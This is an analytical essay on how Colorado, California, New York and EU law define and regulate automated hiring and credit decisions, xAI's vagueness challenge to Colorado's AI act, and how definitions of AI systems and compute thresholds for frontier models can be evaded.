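An employer with offices in Denver and Los Angeles, large enough for the CCPA to apply, receives 500 applications for one job. Its software scores them all and discards the 400 lowest-scoring. A recruiter reads the other 100 along with their scores, interviews some of the applicants, and hires one.

In California, the same software can be covered for some applicants and not for others. It is covered for the 400 applicants because nobody looked at them. It is probably not covered for the 100, as long as the recruiter understands the scores, weighs the rest of each file and is free to disagree.

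Colorado's act covers the 400 under either standard. The score was the only factor, so it can't be trifling, and it decided the outcome. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) describes a similar case in which software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interviews and the other 77 get notices. The 99 whose applications the recruiter read and rejected are less clear. If they had low scores, the department presumes material influence, and under Standard 2 the employer can rebut that by showing what else the recruiter considered.

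New York's rule also covers the 400, because the employer considered only the score. In the EU, the 400 rejections are decisions "based solely on automated processing", and after the SCHUFA ruling a vendor that produced the score may also have duties.

In Colorado, each of the 400 applicants would receive a letter within 30 days describing the decision and the software's part in it, and could then ask for a person to review the decision. In California, they would get a notice beforehand and could ask how the software had processed their information. California also generally requires a business to offer either a way to opt out or a human appeal, but Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that assess only a person's ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. The California applicants may therefore learn more about the software but have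 no right to a human appeal.

Colorado's rules may still give an employer a way out for the 400. Crenshaw reports that the interim draft lets companies rebut the presumption with "consistently applied hard cut-offs". The August text of Standard 1 gave the example of a minimum GPA, which a person sets and anyone can check. An employer might argue that the phrase also covers its own rule of rejecting every score below 80. That argument should fail because the cut-off is applied to the software's opinion, but the final wording ought to make that plain.

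### When the score becomes a summary

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers to expect coverage under either standard if a tool ranks or scores people. A vendor can respond by replacing the score with a short written summary of each of the 500 applications. The recruiter reads the summaries, keeps 100 applicants, and never opens the other 400 résumés.

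In California, removing the score does not change whether the rules apply, because the test is what the reviewer does. A recruiter who reads only summaries has not analyzed "other relevant information", since the résumés are relevant and the recruiter has not read them. If the recruiter does read them, the employer falls outside the rules even if the score is still displayed.

In Colorado the redesign might work. The act excludes a tool that someone uses only to condense, arrange, translate or pass along information "for human review of administrative processing". The quoted phrase could mean that the exclusion covers only the checking of clerical work, so it would not apply to hiring. It may also be a slip for "human review *or* administrative processing", which would make the exclusion very broad. The phrase was already in the work group's March draft, the legislature enacted it, and the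 department's draft rules repeat it.

A second exclusion covers software that summarizes information for human review, provided it doesn't produce a score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction "or other inference" that materially influences the decision. The August draft rules define "other inference" as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". A tool would therefore lose the exclusion if its summary called someone "a strong leader", which is a characterization, or if it listed summaries in order of merit, which is a ranking.

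A summary that states no opinions is a hard case. Suppose the software writes that one applicant "led a team of twelve and cut delivery errors by a third", and that another, with a similar record, "has worked in three warehouses since 2019". Both statements are true. The vendor may have trained the software on the employer's past hires, so that it picks flattering facts for applicants it predicts the employer will like. The recruiter chooses the first applicant and sincerely believes that the software gave her no advice.

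It is unclear whether this counts as an "inference." The argument for covering it is that the choice of facts works like a recommendation, and the recruiter is less likely to question a summary than a number. The argument against is that every summary leaves things out, so if selection is enough, the exclusion covers nothing. An investigator could narrow the dispute by writing pairs of equally good résumés, running them through the software and checking whether recruiters who read only the summaries keep favoring one kind of applicant.

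The redesign probably takes the tool outside New York's law, which covers only tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation. Dropping the number would help the vendor much less under EU law, where the test would be whether the recruiter "draws strongly" on the summaries.

### Exits that need only paperwork

Some ways to avoid coverage under Colorado's act require no change to the software or to what recruiters do. The clearest is the exclusion for chat systems. Technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language, to answer questions or make recommendations, is not ADMT if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in one.

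The 2024 act had a weaker version of this exclusion. It required a policy prohibiting "discriminatory or harmful" content, and it no longer applied if the system became a substantial factor in a decision despite that policy. The 2026 act dropped the substantial-factor safeguard.

Suppose our recruiter pastes all 500 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot whose terms forbid using it for hiring, and asks for the best 100. Whether the chatbot is ADMT depends on who counts as the "person" in the act's phrase "intended by a person". If the employer counts, the first condition fails, because the employer plainly intended the chatbot for hiring. The act then applies, and the other 400 applicants get their letters. The employer would reply that the clause refers to the company that offers the chatbot, since sellers do the contracting, advertising and marketing. On that reading, the employer avoids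 the act by using the chatbot in a way its terms forbid.

The first reading is better, partly because legislators added the words "by a person", which were not in the work group's draft. But the employer's reading is defensible, and the ambiguity exists only because the exclusion is part of the definition of ADMT, where it can protect the user as well as the maker.

There is a decent argument for protecting the maker. A company with millions of users can't know which of them are screening job applicants, and the employer is better placed to send the letters. The act divides responsibility the same way elsewhere. A developer has to give its customers documentation only if it marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the tool for consequential decisions. If it later learns that a customer is using the tool that way, its duties depend on whether the use fits the contract. A vendor of hiring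 software can't rely on a disclaimer, because its marketing would contradict it, but a vendor of "workforce insights" might be able to. The maker of a component is also exempt if someone built it into a hiring tool without the maker's "actual knowledge", which gives the maker a reason not to ask how its component is used.

California's definition has no equivalent. Whether the regulations apply depends on what the business did with the output, whatever the chatbot's terms say. Their weak point is the reviewer, because a company's written procedure can describe a trained person analyzing every file while its clerk spends ten seconds approving each rejection.

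| What the employer does | California | Colorado, under Standard 2 | Is paperwork enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scores 500 and discards 400 | Covered for the 400 | Covered for the 400 | No |
| A clerk approves the 400 rejections in seconds | Covered | Covered | Only if nobody checks |
| A trained recruiter reads all 500 files, with scores | Outside | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut | No, someone has to do the reading |
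| Summaries replace scores, and the recruiter reads only those | Probably covered | Outside if the summaries avoid opinions, and perhaps even then inside | No, the vendor changes the product |
| A general chatbot picks 100, against its own terms | Covered for the 400 | Disputed | Yes, on the employer's reading |

### Clarity or loopholes?

Business groups think Colorado's act still covers too much. In its July *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA called "non-de minimis factor" a "significantly lower threshold" than California's test. In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that the draft rules risked covering ordinary business activity. NetChoice, another trade group, wanted concrete examples separating covered tools from those that merely organize information.

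They have a point about clarity, since a company can't look up whether a 20% weight is de minimis. Standard 2, which Crenshaw welcomes, gives companies better odds but little more certainty. "Significantly larger" is as vague as "non-de minimis", and a company now has to compare two influences on a decision instead of judging one.

Crenshaw's strongest objection is that the presumption "penalizes accuracy", because a good recruiter and good software will both reject an unqualified applicant, and their agreement proves nothing about influence. That is true of any single case, but the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and the employer has the recruiter's notes. A company that makes careful decisions should be able to rebut the presumption easily. Companies whose recruiters don't record their reasoning will find it hard, and regulators ought to be suspicious of those cases.

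In July, EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for rules "closing some of the loopholes in the legislative text". After the October hearing, EPIC reported that its lawyer Kara Williams had testified that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". The summary and chatbot exclusions support her criticism fairly well. It applies less to the August draft's disclosure rules, which include a sample notice for a rejected applicant whose automated score was "equally weighted" with the interviewers' scores. New York's rule probably wouldn't cover an employer using that formula.

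Much will depend on enforcement, and only the Attorney General can enforce the act. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before he can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Crenshaw quotes his department as promising to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". For the first fiscal year, the legislature gave the department $46,190, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

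Deployers, the act's word for companies that use covered software, must keep records for three years. A company that decides its software doesn't materially influence anything isn't a deployer, so the act doesn't require it to keep the records that would show whether it was right. The presumption reduces this problem, because a company with no records will struggle to rebut it, but only once the Attorney General's office asks.

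## Challenging a law as too vague: xAI's suit against Colorado

A company that can't easily stay outside a definition can ask a court to strike the definition down. On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block Colorado's 2024 act on AI decisions, arguing in part that its terms were too vague. Colorado repealed the act five weeks later, before it took effect, and no judge has ruled on the claim. The suit has still delayed enforcement of the replacement law, which xAI has not yet challenged.

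### When a vague law is void

Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law is void for vagueness if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. But nearly every statute has some borderline cases, and how many a court will tolerate depends on the kind of law.

Courts are fairly tolerant of vagueness in business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A store that sold pipes and roach clips challenged the rule before the village had enforced it, and the Supreme Court sided with the village. The Court reasoned that businesses can be expected to read the laws that govern them and can ask officials what a rule means. It also tolerated more uncertainty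 where the penalties were civil. Finally, it held that a business whose conduct a law clearly covers can't challenge the law for being unclear when applied to others.

Courts apply the vagueness rule more strictly to criminal laws. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a federal law that imposed at least 15 years in prison on some gun offenders with three earlier violent felonies. One clause counted any crime that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Supreme Court had tried to explain the clause in four earlier cases before striking it down. It saw no general problem with judging whether a person's actual conduct had created a "substantial risk". The Court also rejected the idea that a vague law is valid if it clearly covers some conduct. That leaves some doubt about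 how far the rule against challenging a law because it is vague as applied to others still goes.

Courts are also strict about vagueness when a law affects speech, because people who can't tell what it prohibits tend to avoid saying things that are legal.

### What xAI objected to

The 2024 act required developers of a "high-risk artificial intelligence system" to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", and to describe their efforts to customers, the public and the Attorney General. Only the Attorney General, Phil Weiser, could enforce it, with penalties of $20,000 per violation. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six claims in 75 pages, and about four of those pages cover vagueness.

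xAI's main argument is about free speech. It says the act would have forced it to change Grok's answers to suit Colorado's views on race and fairness, and to publish statements about bias on which researchers disagree. Its interstate-commerce argument is that the act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. If a health care company with no offices in Colorado used Grok in a medical decision about a visiting Coloradan, xAI could have been liable. xAI also says the act violated the guarantee of equal protection, because it exempted software used to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

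On April 24, the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI regulation. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, it may join any equal protection case that the US Attorney General certifies as important, so the judge had to let the department in. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the department raised only an equal protection claim. It argued that Colorado's act pushed companies to adjust their software by race and sex until the statistical gaps disappeared, and that the exemption let them discriminate on purpose.

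The department left the vagueness claim to xAI. Its interest went beyond this case. President Trump had criticized the Colorado act in a December 2025 executive order, and a federal proposal still singled it out two months after its repeal (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### Which terms were really vague?

A judge would have tested the act more strictly if it regulated speech. Colorado could argue that the act instead regulated decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The Supreme Court has said that a ban on discriminatory hiring isn't a speech law just because it forces an employer to take down a "white applicants only" sign. Colorado's argument is weaker for the act's disclosure duties, which require a company to write something.

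xAI's vagueness claim therefore leans on its free-speech claim. If a judge agreed that the act censored Grok, xAI would hardly need to prove vagueness as well. If the judge disagreed, the more lenient test for business regulation would probably apply. xAI could reply that $20,000 per violation is hardly mild. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in a 2018 deportation case that civil penalties can be harsher than criminal ones and deserve no easier test, though he wrote only for himself on that point.

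The terms themselves differ a good deal in how much the legislature explained.

| Term xAI attacked | What the 2024 act said about it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| "High-risk artificial intelligence system" | Makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one, with a definition of that phrase too | Little, because the definition was so broad |
| "Algorithmic discrimination" | "Unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on any of 12 listed traits or another protected one | Who has to perceive a "perceived" trait |
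| "Reasonable care" | No definition, but a presumption in favor of developers that met the act's other requirements | Which tests for bias are enough |
| "High-level summaries" of training data | No definition | How much detail to give |
| "Credible report" of discrimination | No definition | Whether one complaint is enough |
| "Diversity" and "historical discrimination" | No definition | Which groups count, and how far back |

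xAI's objection to "high-risk artificial intelligence system" is its weakest. It calls the definition "so amorphous it encompasses virtually all uses of AI systems". But a definition that covers practically everything is broad, and companies can easily tell that it covers them. Earlier in its complaint, xAI itself states that Grok is a high-risk system under the act because customers use it to make consequential decisions. Under *Hoffman Estates*, that admission probably defeats its objection to this term. In its vagueness argument, xAI also quotes only the sentence saying that a substantial factor "includes any use" of AI output as a basis for a decision, and omits the requirement that the output be capable of altering the outcome.

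xAI had a reason to say that the act covered Grok. Federal courts hear a challenge to a law that nobody has enforced only if the law really threatens the plaintiff. But xAI quotes the Supreme Court's test, under which it is enough that the plaintiff's conduct is "arguably" forbidden. It could have called Grok arguably high-risk and kept its objection intact.

The admission doesn't settle whether the other terms are too vague, because a developer can know that a law covers it and still not know what the law requires. xAI asks who has to perceive a "perceived" trait in the definition of "algorithmic discrimination". Congress used the phrase "actual or perceived" in the 2009 federal hate crimes law, and people go to prison under that law. Software makes the phrase harder to apply. Suppose a lender's model has no data on ethnicity but gives lower scores to people with certain surnames. It would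 be odd to say that the model, or the lender, perceived anyone's ethnicity. But the scores would still have a differential impact based on people's actual ethnicity, so the state wouldn't need to show that anyone perceived it.

"Reasonable care" is a familiar standard from negligence law. Drivers and doctors can work with it partly because they can see what other drivers and doctors do. xAI makes a better point in its free-speech argument when it notes that researchers have catalogued dozens of fairness measures and don't agree on which to use. These measures can conflict, since software that advances the same share of men and women may still wrongly reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. A developer of a general chatbot had no settled practice to follow, though the act's presumption would have given it something to aim for.

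The act's diversity exemption was genuinely vague. xAI asks whether "historical discrimination" includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century, and the text doesn't define the term clearly enough to settle this. Suppose a hospital uses software to find more male nurses, and an engineering firm uses the same software to find more women. The Attorney General could excuse the firm and sue the hospital, or the reverse, and defend either choice from the text. This is a reasonable complaint about arbitrary enforcement, but a weaker one about fair notice to xAI, which doesn't want to use the exemption and objects to its existence.

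### Could the Attorney General have filled the gaps?

xAI counts Weiser's power to write rules against the act, since the same official would decide what its terms meant and whom to sue. But many regulators do both, and *Hoffman Estates* treats the power as a point in a law's favor. A business that can ask what a rule means has less reason to complain, and a federal court has to consider any narrower reading that the state's enforcement agency has adopted. This matters more for a state law than for the CFAA. The Supreme Court could settle that law's meaning in *Van Buren*, whereas a federal judge can only predict how Colorado's courts would read a Colorado statute.

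When xAI sued, the act was less than twelve weeks from taking effect and Weiser had adopted no rules to implement it, so the complaint about notice was stronger than it would have been a year later. Rules could easily have fixed some of the gaps. A standard form would have shown how "high-level" a summary could be, a rule could have specified whether a single complaint counts as a "credible report", and a list of accepted tests would have clarified "reasonable care".

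"Historical discrimination" would have been much harder to fix. Weiser could have removed the vagueness by listing the groups and periods that qualified. But a state official would then have had to decide which groups' history justified special treatment, and xAI and the Justice Department were already attacking the exemption on equal protection grounds.

Rulemaking can also leave a term about as vague as before, as the "significantly larger role" test in the replacement act's draft rules shows. Crenshaw correctly objects that the department's promise to focus on egregious violations comes with no examples and does not bind future enforcement decisions. Weiser's last term ends in January 2027, so a successor will decide whether to keep the promise. However, the replacement act generally gives a company a warning and 60 days to fix a violation, and a company that gets both would have trouble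 showing that it lacked notice.

### California said no, and Ohio's law fell

xAI had raised vagueness before, in a suit it filed in December 2025 against a California law known as AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they trained on. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists the other claims as compelled speech and the taking of property without compensation. The law applies to models released since 2022, including ones that people rarely use now, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

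California's phrase "high-level summary" is almost identical to the one xAI later challenged in Colorado. But California's legislators listed what the summary must contain, such as the number of data points, which a developer may give as a general range. A developer therefore knows which items to cover, though it may be unsure how much to write about each.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in Riverside, California, refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" for xAI, but a preliminary injunction usually requires that success be likely. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he faulted xAI for "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.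 Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that he did not hold that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed.

The Colorado vagueness claim has the same weakness, because it consists largely of questions, such as how many consumer reports a developer must receive before it has to act. xAI would do better to describe a disclosure it tried to write and explain why it couldn't tell whether it was enough to comply.

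Challengers sometimes win on vagueness. An Ohio law required social media sites to get a parent's consent before letting children under 16 open accounts. It exempted "established" and "widely recognized" news outlets but gave no criteria for identifying them. In February 2024 a federal judge in Columbus blocked the law in a suit by the trade group NetChoice, finding that it probably violated free speech and was probably too vague. He thought the wording of the exemption invited arbitrary enforcement. He made the block permanent in 2025, and Ohio appealed.

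Like Ohio's exemption, Colorado's diversity exemption let an official choose who was excused. But Ohio's decided which publishers could reach children without a parent's permission, so the strict test for speech plainly applied. Colorado's decided which recruiting or lending programs were excused, and a judge who saw those as business conduct could have accepted looser wording.

### What the lawsuit changed

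Most of what led Colorado to repeal its 2024 act happened before xAI sued. Within weeks of signing the act, Governor Polis joined Weiser and the act's sponsor in promising to revise it. In May 2025, Polis and Weiser asked legislators to delay it until January 2027. That August, Weiser called the act "really problematic", and legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026. xAI quotes these doubts at length, and the official it sued had already agreed publicly that the law needed fixing.

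Businesses had also been complaining about the definitions for two years. In March 2026, before the suit, Polis's working group of business and consumer representatives unanimously backed a draft replacement for the 2024 act, Coltrain and Klamann reported in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*. One member, a venture investor, said the 2024 act's reporting duties and broad definitions were "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses". The new act's central test came from that draft, so the suit can't have had much influence on the test.

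The suit may have affected when Colorado rewrote the act. Two attempts at a rewrite had failed in 2025 under much the same pressure, and no bill was before the legislature when xAI filed. Polis signed one five weeks later. But the session was ending in May and the old act was due to take effect in June, so legislators had good reason to hurry anyway. They had less reason to hurry once the state had agreed in court not to enforce the act.

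That agreement is the one clear effect of the suit. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a pause that all the parties had requested. His order, in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Weiser from penalizing or even investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has not yet made that request and has until 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to do so. The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same session, which includes the new one.

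If Weiser adopts the rules on December 31, xAI can wait until January 28 to file. If the judge then rules on April 30, the state can never penalize a violation from before May 15, when the new act would have been in force for four and a half months. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's promise as protecting xAI, but the wording of the order covers violations by anyone, including employers with no part in the case.

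xAI got no such agreement in Minnesota, where it sued on July 27, 2026 over a ban on software that makes fake nude images. The ban was to take effect five days later. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to block it mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the state enacted it. xAI raised free speech there and not vagueness. In Colorado, it can wait for the final rules without a judge holding the delay against it.

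The Colorado case was still open in mid-November, with no ruling and no amended complaint. If xAI continues, it will have to rewrite much of its argument. Legislators dropped the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, so the diversity exemption no longer has any effect. The obvious new target is the phrase "materially influence". xAI would again have to show that the law threatens it. Its April complaint would help, because xAI says there that it is signing up customers who would use Grok in decisions about lending, insurance and housing.

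The same passage could hurt xAI if it ever argued that the new act doesn't cover its chat system. A chat system falls outside the act only if nobody has marketed or contracted for its use in such decisions, and Weiser's successor could quote xAI's complaint to dispute that xAI meets this condition.

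## "AI system" and "frontier model": defining by technique, by use and by computing power

Colorado now regulates software by its role in a decision, so its legislators hardly had to define artificial intelligence. Most other lawmakers try to define it, usually by technique, meaning how the software works. The European Union adds a list of uses, and for the largest models the EU, California and New York count the computing operations used in training. Each method gives companies a different way to stay outside the law.

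### A sundial as artificial intelligence

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel collected one hundred laws, strategies and agreements on AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and coded their definitions word by word. He found that 32 of the texts had no definition, and that a quarter of the jurisdictions used a definition that would treat a sundial as AI.

Some definitions cover a sundial because of how they describe what AI is made of. They require an "engineered" system, which in the dictionary sense means one designed and built using scientific principles, and sundial makers use astronomy. Others require a "machine-based" system, which covers a $20 wristwatch, since even a ramp or a lever is a simple machine. Weitzel also uses the example of a dollar-store calculator, which is harder to dismiss because a calculator at least takes an input and works out an answer.

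Weitzel is right that these words exclude almost nothing, but they matter less than the sundial example suggests. Much of his sample is not legally binding. The texts without a definition include the Bletchley Declaration, a statement that governments issued at an AI summit in 2023, which places no legal obligations on companies. Weitzel also accepts that other parts of a definition can make up for a loose word.

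Two of his other findings bear more directly on how litigants could exploit definitions. The first concerns the 36 texts that define AI by its resemblance to people. These definitions cover weak software that seems human, such as ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that fooled some users with a script of a page and a half. They can also miss powerful software that fails in ways people don't. GPT-4 did better than most people who take the bar exam, but it couldn't count the Rs in "strawberry". A developer could cite such mistakes to argue that its product lacks human-like ability.

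Weitzel also found that 48 of the texts apply to a "system", and that no law or policy he reviewed defines the word. He imagines an app for hiring outdoor workers that checks a weather app to estimate how many are needed. If a system includes everything the hiring app depends on, the weather company has to follow the rules on hiring software. A vendor can also use the missing definition to avoid the rules, by splitting one product into several "systems" and arguing that the part that matters isn't AI.

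### The EU's definition, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the most prominent legal definition of AI. The European Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025, but they don't bind courts.

| Words in the act | How the Commission reads them | What they exclude |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | It runs on hardware and software | Practically nothing |
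| "varying levels of autonomy" | It can act with some independence from people | Tools that a person operates entirely by hand |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional, because of the word "may" | Nothing |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers wrote down, or that the system picked up from data | Practically nothing |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | It uses machine learning, or reasons from encoded knowledge | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
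| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Examples of outputs | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | It affects its surroundings | Very little |

Weitzel jokes about the definition's first clause, because the act's preamble explains that "machine-based" means that AI systems run on machines. The most important word in the definition is "infers". The preamble adds that the definition should not cover systems based on rules that people alone defined.

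If a lender's analyst decides that each late payment takes ten points off an applicant's score and types that formula into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet is outside the act because it infers nothing. The Commission treats ordinary spreadsheet software as basic data processing.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is much harder. The lender gives a program the records of 10,000 old loans, and the program finds the weights that best predict which borrowers failed to repay. With invented weights, the result might be

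probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1 + 0.8 × (late payments) − 0.03 × (income in thousands of euros)

An applicant who earns €40,000 and has never paid late gets z = −2.2, which is a 10% chance of default. Three late payments raise z to 0.2 and the chance to 55%.

The program learned these weights from data, which is how the act's preamble describes machine learning. But in its guidelines the Commission excluded from the definition systems that speed up or approximate established optimization methods, and gave linear and logistic regression as examples. A bank could cite that passage to argue that its credit model isn't AI. A regulator would answer that the passage is about optimization, not predicting how people will behave. The regulator has the better argument, because the act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and lenders have long built credit scores with logistic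 regression. Excluding every use of the method would exclude many of the scores that lawmakers had in mind.

The bank could also try to hide where the weights came from by having an analyst copy 0.8 and 0.03 into a spreadsheet and delete the program that found them. The spreadsheet would give every applicant the same score as before and look just like the one with the hand-written formula. It should still be covered, because its rule was not defined solely by people. The word "solely" helped companies under the EU's older rule on automated decisions, where any human contribution could exempt a decision. Here the same idea works against them, because any contribution from machine learning can keep a system covered. An inspector would still need the development records to tell the two spreadsheets apart.

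A language model is an easy case. Developers train it on text rather than writing the rules it uses to answer, and it produces content. Most models stop learning once they are released, but this doesn't exclude them because adaptiveness is optional.

Weitzel argues that companies in Europe held back products, citing uncertainty about the law, rather than welcoming unclear wording that they could work around. His evidence includes Apple's 2024 announcement that it would delay AI features there. He concedes that businesses may complain about a law whatever its quality, and withholding a product also puts pressure on lawmakers.

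### Deciding for yourself that you are not high-risk

Falling under the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system places little burden on most companies, because the heavy duties depend on what a system is for. The act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit, education and policing. The provider of a high-risk system (the developer that puts it on the market) must manage its risks, keep technical records and design it for human oversight.

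Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk even if the system's use is on the list. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", a phrase close to the one Colorado later chose. It must also meet at least one of four conditions.

| Condition | An example in the spirit of the act's preamble |
|---|---|
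| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents, or spotting duplicates |
| It improves the result of work that a person has finished | Polishing the wording of a letter |
| It detects patterns in past decisions and doesn't replace the human assessment without proper review | Flagging grades that depart from a teacher's usual marking |
| It does preparatory work for an assessment | Translating or indexing the files |

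No official approves this conclusion in advance, so a provider's lawyers might argue that almost anything is "preparatory". The act blocks the most obvious abuse by treating a system on the list as high-risk whenever it profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like their work performance, finances or behavior. A provider can therefore take a tool that translates résumés out of the high-risk category, but not one that scores them.

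Splitting the product shouldn't help much either. Suppose a vendor's language model rates each applicant from 1 to 10 on ten qualities, and a formula written by a manager adds up the ratings. The model profiles the applicant because rating her is a way of evaluating her, even if the vendor calls the model preparatory and says the formula isn't AI. A tool that only summarizes résumés is harder to classify. Whether a selective summary evaluates anyone is much the same dispute that Colorado will have over the word "inference" in its law.

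Article 6(4) requires a provider that uses this exemption to write down its reasoning before it sells the system and to show it to the authorities if they ask. The provider must also register the system in a mostly public EU database and state which condition it relies on. New York City has no similar requirements for hiring software, so researchers there couldn't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law.

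In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delete the registration duty to save companies paperwork, though they would still have had to keep their written reasoning. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states kept the duty in the amendments they negotiated in May 2026. It was worth keeping because, without a register, an authority has to guess which providers to ask for their reasoning. A register also lets companies see when a competitor has declared a similar product harmless, and lets researchers count how often vendors rely on each condition.

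An authority that thinks a provider misclassified a system can order it to comply. The act also provides for fines if the provider did so to avoid the rules, but that intent will be hard to prove against a company whose memo is wrong yet plausible. Nobody knows yet how companies will use the exit, because the same amendments postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

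### Counting operations

General-purpose models posed a different problem for lawmakers because they have no single use to list. Cavello and colleagues describe compute thresholds as a way to capture particular major AI companies, and compare these thresholds with the EU rule that imposes stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

A compute threshold classifies a model by the number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train it. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California kept the number in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. The EU set its threshold at one-tenth of that number.

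| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| What crossing it means | The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk | The model is a "frontier model" |
| Extra test | None | The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Can a developer above the line get out? | Yes, in exceptional cases, if it persuades the Commission | No |
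| Can officials bring in a model below the line? | Yes, the Commission can designate one | No, legislators would have to change the law |

New York's legislators passed their own version, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which used tests based on a developer's spending on computing. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, they amended it in 2026 to match California's approach, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

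The EU's threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, which stands unless someone disproves it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its benchmark performance or the number of businesses that use it. Stopping just below the threshold, at 9 × 10^24 operations, therefore gains a developer much less in Europe than stopping at 9 × 10^25 does in California.

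### What goes into the count

A threshold has no borderline cases in the number itself. The disputes are about which operations to add up.

The simplest way to avoid the definition would be to train in stages and count each one separately. California's legislators prevented this by including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations in the first stage and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so it is covered.

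The total is less clear when two companies share the work. If one company does the first stage of training and sells the model to an unrelated company that does the second, the model is as capable and has had as much training as if one company had done both. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the 10^26 threshold, and each company could say that it stayed under it. The rule usefully protects a start-up that downloads a huge model and adapts it slightly. Under Europe's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

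Distillation is a larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a bigger "teacher". Here is an invented case:

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 |
| Having the teacher write answers for the student to learn from | 1 × 10^25 |
| Training the student | 3 × 10^25 |

The preamble of the EU act counts the computing power used to generate synthetic data, so the student's total is 4 × 10^25 operations, well over the European threshold. In California, the student is under the threshold whether or not that computing counts. Much of the student's ability comes from the teacher's training, but neither law clearly adds that training to the student's total. The California developer still has duties because of the teacher, but it doesn't have to publish the report required for a new frontier model when it releases the student. The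 student may be the only one of the two models that customers ever use.

New York's legislators had seen this, and their June 2025 text also covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. That wording accounts for abilities passed from one model to another, but it makes coverage depend on which model's answers a developer used. This is easy to establish when one company made both models, and difficult when a rival collected the answers through ordinary accounts.

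### How fast a threshold grows old

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate holds, the computing needed to match a model that once took 10^26 operations is

10^26 / 6^t

after t years. Some earlier estimates were closer to threefold a year, so the table gives both.

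| | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
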